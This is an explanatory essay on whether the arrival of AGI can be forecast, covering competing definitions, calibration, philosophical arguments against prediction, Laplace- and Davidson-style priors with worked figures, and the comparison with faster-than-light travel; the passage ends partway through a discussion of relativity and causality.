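# Can the arrival of AGI be predicted, and how far should companies that say it is near be believed?

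## What a forecast of AGI claims, and who makes such forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Several companies say they intend to build it. People disagree about when they will succeed, and some hold that nobody can know. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that some leaders of AI companies place AGI one to four years away. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it. The review also cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 2047.

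These positions contradict one another less than they seem to, because the people who hold them are often talking about different things.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most".

Researchers who survey their colleagues usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. In the recent large surveys, this means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That standard is far stricter than the charter's, which requires "most" rather than "every" and has no condition about cost. But an earlier survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016, used the same name for a lower standard, machines that can "carry out most human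 professions at least as well as a typical human". A median year for HLMI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which survey it comes from.

Some definitions of AGI include a test. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the test would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues split general intelligence into ten domains taken from the psychology of human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. They adapted psychological tests to each domain, with a well-educated adult as the standard. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term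 memory among the worst gaps.

A system could write software, keep accounts, draft contracts and answer customers better than nearly everyone who does these things for a living, yet have no body and never have come up with a scientific theory. It would be AGI under OpenAI's charter if most economically valuable work happens at a desk. It would not be HLMI as the recent surveys use the term, because it could not do physical work such as laying bricks, and it would presumably fail the Einstein Test. Conversely, a system might rederive general relativity from the physics of 1911 and still be unable to keep track of one customer's complaint from week to week, which would rule it out of many jobs.

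The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than any disagreement about the technology does. In the survey with the 2047 median, the median answer to a question about the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two questions would sound nearly the same to most people.

Definitions of AGI have long differed. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one definition to debates on international security in 1997. That definition described systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. The lowest level, "Emerging", corresponds to unskilled humans. Companies have also defined AGI for commercial purposes. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, describes an agreement between Microsoft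 and OpenAI that ties AGI to returns of around $100 billion for early investors.

### Three events that go by one name

Even with a definition fixed, "AGI arrives in 2030" could refer to any of three events. The capability might exist for the first time, most likely inside the company that developed it. People might be using it widely, in ordinary products and jobs. Or it might have begun to measurably change productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Sarma and colleagues build their review around this distinction and point out that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast its effect on the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

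How long the gaps last is uncertain. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the ChatGPT figure counts people who had tried a program, while electricity took decades to raise productivity largely because factories had to be rebuilt around it. Quick adoption of AI is some evidence that the gaps will be shorter this time, but it is weaker evidence about the last gap than about the one before it.

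Outsiders may also be unable to see the first event. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME that before the end of 2026 the company would have a system that he would consider AGI, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Mark Chen, who leads research there, put the company about 80% of the way to the goal. Infobae rightly adds that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. Altman's statement has a date, which many forecasts lack. But it concerns OpenAI's own systems and Altman is the judge, so if he announces in December that the condition is met, it is hard to see what would prove him wrong. His statement also implies nothing about how many people will be using the system a year later.

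People who worry about the dangers of AI often have other events in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists several that people confuse when they talk about how much time is left, including when AI has taken over AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Either could come well before AGI has any visible effect on the economy.

### Dates, probabilities and calibration

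A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a *timeline*. The most useful kind spreads probabilities over years. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050, leaving 20% for later dates or never. The year when the cumulative probability reaches 50% is the median, and it is usually the only number that appears in headlines. But two people can share a median of 2035 while one gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in the next two years and the other gives it 25%. That difference may matter more than the median to a government deciding what to prepare for.

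A date with no probability attached is worse, because hardly anything counts against it. In October 2026 Hassabis said that AGI could be two to three years away; ten months earlier he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). "Could" might mean that AGI was nearly certain by the end of 2029 or that it had one chance in three. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the first forecast was badly wrong, but the miss barely counts against the second. Without probabilities, nobody can tell how far he changed his mind either, since each range might cover all the dates he thought possible or only the middle of them.

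The AI Futures Project publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. In a recent forecast reported by thezvi, its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The range is wide, but the forecast specifies an event, a deadline, a condition and a probability, so someone who disagrees can say by how much.

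However, a single outcome can't show whether such a number was a good one, since a forecast of 50% is compatible with the event happening or not happening. People can check a long run of forecasts for calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 unrelated events. If about 70 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Luck alone will typically shift the count by five or so in either direction, so 66 or 75 would be no cause for concern. If only 50 happen, the forecaster was overconfident, and anyone who hears "70%" from the same person again should probably treat it as closer to even odds.

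Good forecasters are calibrated, but they also give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

AGI fits badly into this scheme because, under any one definition, it can arrive only once. Probabilities for each of the next twenty years are not twenty independent forecasts, since they all depend on the same event. So nobody has a track record on AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The nearest substitute is a record on smaller questions that resolve sooner, such as how well next year's systems will do on a particular test. Such a record is useful, but skill at those questions may not carry over to an event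 without precedent.

### What "it can't be predicted" may mean

People who say that nobody can predict AGI may be making any of three claims, and these differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is that no one can give an exact date for AGI. Almost everybody accepts this, including people who expect AGI soon; OpenAI's charter states that the timeline "remains uncertain". Forecasts can still be very useful without an exact date, just as a life insurer can price a policy without knowing the day the customer will die.

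A much stronger claim is that no one can give a useful probability. This situation is usually called deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities or cannot justify the ones they offer. Sarma and colleagues lend the claim some support by observing that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But inconclusive evidence is not enough to establish it. In *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse reviews the arguments for short and long timelines and finds no conclusive evidence either way, yet she still reasons about probabilities. She reports a common view, which one may doubt, that AGI will come either before 2030 or much later, because spending on computing can't keep growing at its present rate for long. On that view, she says, the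 chance of AGI arriving in any given year would begin to fall after 2030.

The claim that no useful probability exists also rules out confident forecasts that AGI is far off, which people who make the claim sometimes overlook. If nobody can justify "likely before 2030", nobody can justify "very unlikely before 2050" either. A person who says that AGI's arrival is unknowable but certainly a long way off is still making a forecast.

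Finally, some people mean that the question has no clear meaning. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender take roughly this position in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They write that the term lacks a precise meaning and refers to no particular imminent technology, and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it. This is a fair objection to a bare claim that "AGI is coming very soon", and the variety of definitions above supports it. It is weaker against a forecast that includes its own test. Someone can think the Einstein Test is a poor measure of general intelligence and still understand what it would mean for a system to pass it.

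Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public post probabilities, have to write down in advance what would settle a question. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this precision makes the target narrower and easier to reach than what most people mean by AGI. If they are right, dates from such platforms will tend to be too early for the broader idea. And if "AGI" means nothing, as Hanna and Bender object, then the claim that it is decades away is as meaningless as the claim that it is near.

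### Who forecasts, and what they stand to gain

These forecasts come from heads of AI companies, AI researchers who answer surveys, members of forecasting platforms, analysts who fit models to trends in computing power or test results, economists, and critics of the industry. Many of them stand to gain or lose money, power or reputation depending on whether other people believe them.

Company heads are the obvious case, since investors who expect AGI soon have a reason to fund it now. They can also have motives other than money. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously, as Tom's Guide reports. That aim is respectable, but it gave him a reason besides accuracy for choosing those words. Sceptics can have stakes as well. Hanna and Bender wrote a book called *The AI Con*, and an academic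 who has argued for years that present methods lead nowhere has a reputation that depends on that claim. Such sceptics have far less money at stake than company heads, but the definition still covers them.

A stake in being right about AGI is different from a stake in being believed. An investor who quietly buys data centres loses money if AGI fails to produce a return, and so has good reason to think hard about the odds. If the same investor then promotes AGI in public, the gain comes from persuading others, whether or not the claims are true. Sarma and colleagues treat capital spending as a set of informed bets by people with something to lose, but they also warn that people with stakes in AI companies might push prices on prediction markets to shape what others expect.

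A speaker's vested interest affects how much weight a listener should give their word, but it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive. If a company's chief executive would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, the listener learns very little from the announcement and should not conclude that AGI must be far away. The listener has to look at the evidence itself, including any arguments and measurements the executive offers, which can be judged apart from the executive's motives provided that someone else can check them.

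The stake can affect the facts in one indirect way. If investors believe that AGI is near and therefore pay for more computers and researchers, it may come sooner.

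## Arguments that nobody can know when AGI will arrive

Some people reject every forecast of AGI because they think the date is unknowable. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether to believe a company that says AGI is near over a critic who says it is far off. Their arguments draw on the philosophy of history, the economics of uncertainty, disputes about what AGI is, and stories of inventions that surprised even their inventors.

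### Foreseeing what nobody has discovered

The most general argument is Karl Popper's. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher attacked "historicism", his name for theories, Marx's among them, that claim to predict the course of history from the laws or trends behind it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the reasoning, which at its core runs:

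1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by scientific or other rational means, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper's argument depends almost entirely on the premise that we cannot predict how knowledge will grow. He found this convincing in itself, since "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", and he also offered a formal proof that no predictor, human or mechanical, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. McDonough illustrates the inference with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food. The argument seems to fit AGI especially well, because if building AGI takes discoveries that nobody has made, a forecaster who knew what they were would already have made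 them.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this argument with a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires having the concept.

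The physicist David Deutsch makes a related distinction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for a conclusion that follows from a good explanation, such as the date of an eclipse, and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He observes that people in 1900 had no conception of nuclear power or the internet, so they didn't even think of them as unlikely. By his standard, any date for AGI, even one a century away, is prophecy if it depends on undiscovered ideas.

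MacIntyre's story works because you can only explain a wheel to someone who has never seen one by giving its design. Most predictions of inventions don't require knowing the design. In 1850 a person could predict powered human flight without knowing anything about the shape of the wings. In 1990 a mathematician could predict that someone would settle Fermat's Last Theorem within fifty years without knowing a line of the proof. Definitions of AGI likewise describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it, so foreseeing that somebody will build AGI doesn't require knowing how it will work.

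Predicting when a technology will arrive is harder than predicting that it will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Szilard had correctly foreseen nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He knew the principle behind them, which may be more than anyone knows about AGI, but he could not have added that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

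People can sometimes predict how fast knowledge will grow without predicting what it will contain. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, held roughly for decades, although the engineers of 1970 didn't know how their successors would make the chips of 2000. Sarma and colleagues point out that the industry made the law partly self-fulfilling by planning around it, so its success wasn't purely foresight, and few fields have progressed so regularly. Still, Moore's law shows that Popper's premise has exceptions. Popper also qualified his conclusion as soon as he had stated it, allowing that social scientists, particularly economists, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. "If spending on computing keeps growing at its present rate, systems will pass this test by 2029" is a prediction of this kind.

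How strongly the argument counts against AGI forecasts depends on whether AGI requires a radically new idea. Some researchers believe that existing methods, with more computing power and ordinary engineering, will be enough. If they are right, neither Popper's premise nor MacIntyre's wheel has much to do with the case. Deutsch thinks that AGI needs a new philosophical understanding of how minds create knowledge. If he is right, nobody can date AGI by examining the missing idea, and forecasters can only guess how often ideas of that magnitude appear. Anyone who cites Popper to show that AGI is unpredictable is therefore assuming that existing methods won't be enough, usually without arguing for it.

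### Probabilities with nothing behind them

A forecaster who accepts these arguments might still offer a probability rather than a date. The economist Frank Knight gave a reason to doubt some such numbers in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne producer doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a steady, known share of them do, so the producer can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such figure to use, because there is no large set of similar decisions. Knight called the champagne producer's situation "risk" and the manufacturer's "uncertainty". He noted that the manufacturer will still form an estimate and have some degree of confidence in it.

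Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply similar reasoning to the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by appeal to the forecaster's own judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI, so governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

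Narayanan and Kapoor use car insurance as an example of estimating risk by induction from past cases. An insurer's estimate might differ by 20% depending on which set of past accidents it uses, which is accurate enough to sell policies. For extinction by AI, people have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deduction works for asteroids because scientists can use physics and thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics.

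Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the quarter of AI experts with the highest estimates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The quarter of specialist forecasters with the lowest estimates gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the institute's graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

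Past accuracy can't easily show whose estimates of very rare events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. The second therefore overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, an examiner would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

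Only some of this argument about the risk of extinction applies to the date of AGI. The difficulty with tiny probabilities mostly does not arise, since few forecasters put the chance of AGI within ten years anywhere near one in a million. Forecasts of AGI can also be scored, at least when they include a clear test, whereas nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. The lack of comparisons is a smaller problem too. AGI may have no precedent as an event, but it can be compared with the many other technologies that research fields have spent decades trying to build. Choosing among them still takes a good deal of judgement.

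The objection that there is no theory to work from also applies almost fully to predictions of when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a shaky deduction is estimating how much computing AGI will need from a guess at how much the human brain does, a calculation people make to forecast dates.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests or effects on the economy, and they think a good record on such questions is evidence that a forecaster will do well on later ones. They object to forecasts of AGI mainly because nobody has said precisely enough what would count as AGI, and less because its date is unknowable. When they wrote, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast, but the question defined parity by performance on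 graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so they thought the answer had little relevance to policy.

Defenders of the numbers usually reply that a probability is a degree of belief, and that people can't avoid having those. A student who begins eight years of medical training is in effect betting that AI will not make the training worthless, even if she never puts a number on it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that, on this view, a person's degrees of belief need only be consistent with one another. That makes it legitimate to state a number, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust it, because someone who says 2% and someone who says 90% can both be consistent. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular numbers have too little evidence behind them, and being consistent does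 not supply that evidence.

It may be possible to prepare for AGI without agreeing on a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers handle uncertainty with tools that don't rely on probabilities, because there is so little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with the contingencies for which defence planners prepare. These planners look for plausible and serious scenarios without waiting for everyone to agree how probable each one is. This is sensible advice, but judging a scenario plausible means roughly estimating its probability. Governments don't worry much about alien invasion, as Narayanan and Kapoor remark, because it seems unlikely, even though it would be serious.

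### A date for something with no clear beginning

Some AI researchers think nobody can know when AGI will arrive because no single moment will separate having it from not having it. AI systems improve unevenly, so one might write code like an expert and fail at simple physical reasoning. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, after a study of management consultants who used GPT-4. These researchers argue that no single quantity rises towards AGI and that nobody agrees on how to combine the many that do rise, so there is no threshold and therefore no date. Their argument differs from Hanna and Bender's complaint that the term has no precise meaning, because they accept that each separate ability is real and measurable.

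Sarma and colleagues, who report the argument, reply that a definition requiring human level at *every* task stays coherent however uneven progress is, because AGI then arrives when machines reach that level at the last task. The same reasoning applies to a definition that requires only most tasks. If 100 tasks are listed in the order in which machines first match people at them, AGI arrives with the 100th task under the "every task" definition and with the 51st under the "most tasks" definition. If machines match people at the 51st task in 2029 and at the 100th in 2070, uneven progress has put 41 years between the two arrival dates, but each definition still has a definite one.

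The example also shows why progress is hard to judge. The date when AI can do "every task" depends entirely on the hardest task, which may be the one people know least about. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system better than people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

A range of years can be informative even when a definition is vague. Nobody can name the day Britain became an industrial country, but it was not one in 1700 and it was one by 1900. The objection is therefore stronger against an announcement that AGI arrived on a particular day than against a forecast that spreads its probability over decades.

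Sarma and colleagues mention a deeper worry, that the study of intelligence may resemble what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field before its first paradigm, in which researchers don't yet share standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data may not bring forecasters closer to agreement, because they would disagree about what the data showed. Their disagreement could then last a long time, though some views could still be better than others.

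### Signs that nobody agrees on

AGI might arrive without clear warning, even if it has a definite date. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky infers that a fire alarm, though weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

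Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm. Important inventions often look distant even to the people about to make them. They look more distant to everyone else, because progress depends on the project that knows the most, and outsiders don't know what it knows. Experts also tend to judge the distance by how hard the work feels with this year's tools, even though next year's will be better. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field of neural networks could do at the start of that period. The most common answer was five years. He concludes that people can rarely make confident predictions about the timing of a major development more than a year or two ahead, and that no sign short of AGI itself will persuade everyone.

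His best-known cases are Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi. Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Such anecdotes need some care, since *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives Wright's estimate as a thousand years rather than fifty.

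Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best Winograd score at the time was between 50% and 60%. Within about six weeks, a new paper reported up to 70%, which did not refute the researcher's prediction but made it look less safe. Yudkowsky argues that people who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to name something modest that AI will not be able to do within two years.

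When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

A reader commenting on the essay illustrates the idea with a twenty-sided die that someone rolls until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that produces the 1, the expected number of rolls still to come is twenty. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive in this way, a forecaster could reason correctly, say "about twenty years" every year, and still be surprised when AGI arrives.

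Yudkowsky's essay, however, includes Wright and Fermi because each doubted an invention he then soon achieved. Their cases show that even the best-placed people can be badly wrong, but not how often they are. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Only a full record of forecasts, including the correct ones, could show whether "decades away" has any predictive value.

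The essay also shows more about whether people will agree on the signs of AGI than about whether those signs are evidence. A disputed sign can still change the odds. If a result is three times as likely in a world where AGI is ten years off as in one where it is fifty years off, a reasonable person who sees it should shift towards ten, even if others explain it away. One reader who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did made the converse point that seeing no sign of a breakthrough is weak evidence, but still evidence, that none has happened.

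The argument favours the companies in one respect, since people inside a leading AI project might know that AGI was close before anyone else could. Similarly, by Yudkowsky's account, three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was distant, because he could see how to achieve it. But this is a reason to listen to the companies' forecasts for the next year or so, not for the next ten. Outsiders would also need a way to tell knowledge from salesmanship. Yudkowsky offers none, and thinks that if a few people can predict the timing, nobody else will know to listen to them.

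His forecast of what people would dare to say has held up less well. He expected researchers to feel able to call AGI even ten years away only once the signs were blatant, very soon before it arrived. Heads of AI companies now say it is one to four years away without losing their standing, so either AGI is very near or this forecast was wrong. He was right that experts would keep disagreeing.

### What follows from not knowing

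Yudkowsky and Soares state in their online supplement that "nobody knows right now" when smarter-than-human AI will come. This ignorance counts against a confident "not soon" as much as against a confident "soon", but people often forget this when they turn from criticising forecasts to recommending what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, call forecasts of AI risk too unreliable to use, but write in the same essay that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that. They also want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wondered why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

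Two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, so not knowing when AGI will arrive does not make the chance of it arriving within the next ten years 50%. A more careful way to turn ignorance into a probability goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how probable tomorrow's sunrise is to someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far.

Applied to AGI, Laplace's method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. At the outset, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that *m* more years will fail, given that *n*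 have failed already. The chance of success within those *m* years is whatever remains:

1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If no present system counts as AGI, 70 years have passed without it, and the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

But the method can count research effort instead of years. Discoveries come from work, and AI research now involves far more people and computers than it did in 1956. If the next decade holds as much research effort as all the earlier years together, and we count that past effort as 70 units, the next decade also holds 70 units. The chance of AGI arriving in that decade then rises to 1 − 71/141, or about 50%.

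| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A month since 1956 | 840 | 120 | 12% |
| A year since 2000 | 26 | 10 | 27% |
| A unit of effort, if total effort doubles | 70 | 70 | 50% |

Counting time in months instead of years barely changes the answer of 12%. Counting effort instead of time quadruples it if effort has long been growing by about 7% a year, because total effort then doubles in ten years. With growth of 20% a year, total effort would multiply roughly sixfold, and the same formula would give about 84%. A person who knew nothing about AI could therefore reach 12% or 84%, depending on what they counted, and would have no basis for choosing what to count.

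A worse defect is that in 1956, with no failures yet, the formula would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, identifies the 50% first-year chance as the main fault and builds a more general model to avoid it. He defines AGI strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money.

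Davidson lets the user choose the chance of success in the first trial, the starting year, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. To set the chance for the first trial, he looks at classes of technology that AGI might belong to, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He favours a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first year. Using 1 in 300 and counting years from 1956, he gets a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

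In Davidson's preferred version, if the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in *X*, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1 in *X* + *n*. Laplace's rule sets *X* at 2, so 70 failures lower the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. If *X* is 300, the same 70 failures lower it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so someone who thought from the beginning that AGI would be hard has learned very little from its failure to appear.

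This weakens the common sceptical argument that researchers have promised AGI for seventy years without delivering it. Davidson concludes that a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036 can't rest mainly on that record. It has to come from a belief, formed independently of the research, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. There may be good grounds for that belief, but the seventy years of failure provide little evidence for it.

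Davidson's forecast also depends on what he counts, though less than Laplace's does. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% if he counts researchers' working years and 15% if he counts computing power. If he also starts counting in 2000 and assumes a higher chance of success on the first trial, the three figures become 12%, 25% and 28%. He combines the versions using weights that he says he set by intuition, includes an initial 10% chance that AGI can never be built, and arrives at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices that he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% for 2036.

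A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, called the model useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson's defence is that the trials are a convenient way to describe a probability distribution over the total time, work or computing AGI will take. Using that distribution doesn't require believing that a separate chance event each year decides whether AGI arrives. This answers the objection about trials, but users still need a basis for choosing the distribution, and Davidson admits that his comparisons with other technologies are only suggestive.

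A larger limitation is that Davidson's estimate deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and were told once a year only how many researchers and computers were working on AI, and that AGI had not yet arrived. That person would not know whether the latest systems could barely play draughts or could pass graduate physics exams. Davidson therefore offers his 8% as a starting point for people with more information to revise.

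## Whether AGI is like faster-than-light travel

Davidson compared AGI with technologies that serious researchers believed they could build. Some sceptics compare it instead with faster-than-light travel, which most physicists expect no one will ever achieve.

The strongest argument for the comparison is that anyone can describe a ship that reaches a star ten light years away in a year, or a machine that does all intellectual work as well as people do, but nobody has built either and experts don't agree on a design for either. Both ideas have had enthusiasts for decades, which is no evidence that either is near. On this argument, someone who would dismiss a forecast of faster-than-light ships by 2030 needs a reason to take a forecast of AGI by 2030 more seriously.

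In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) asked readers to imagine someone raising the possibility of faster-than-light travel within a century and then describing one nightmare after another about its misuse. By the end, he wrote, readers would forget climate change and want to stop all the research. Winfield was criticising worry about the singularity, a supposed point at which AI improves itself beyond human control. He thought vivid stories had made the singularity seem likely without any evidence.

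Others have used the comparison differently. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2021) likened belief in AGI to a belief that ever better aeroplanes will eventually turn into a time machine or a hyperspace drive. When somebody on the forum Lemmy argued that nobody could know whether AGI was near or far, a poster called terrific, who claims a doctorate in machine learning, answered that faster-than-light travel could in theory be near too, but that this would be surprising "because we just don't have the technology".

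The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a related argument that relies only on the lack of a design for AGI. In a video quoted in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026), she calls it baseless to say that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. She says that nobody can specify what a machine would have to do to build something smarter than us, and that anyone who could would have built it already. Häggström objects that her argument, like MacIntyre's story of the wheel, would rule out forecasting almost any invention.

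Andrew Ng made a better-known comparison in early 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that he did not work on stopping AI from becoming evil, just as he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. By December he was referring to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015).

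Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which, unlike faster-than-light travel, could eventually happen if people settled there. He meant that too much had to happen first for anyone to work on the problem productively yet, and he guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Companies are trying to build AGI, while overcrowding would be an unintended result of settling Mars.

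### What stands in the way of faster-than-light travel

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, puts an energy barrier in the way. An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy

(γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. The factor γ is about 7 at 99% of the speed of light and about 71 at 99.99%, and it grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*. No finite amount of fuel can therefore bring a ship to the speed of light.

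A ship that avoided this barrier could still violate causality, because observers in relative motion disagree about when distant events happen. Suppose that, by clocks on Earth, a ship covers ten light years in one year. For an observer travelling in the same direction at half the speed of light, the time from departure to arrival is γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*²), or 1.15 × (1 − 5), which is about −4.6 years, so the ship arrives before it leaves. If a second ship can travel equally fast relative to this observer, it can set off for Earth when the first ship arrives and get there about three years before the first ship left, in time to persuade its crew not to go.

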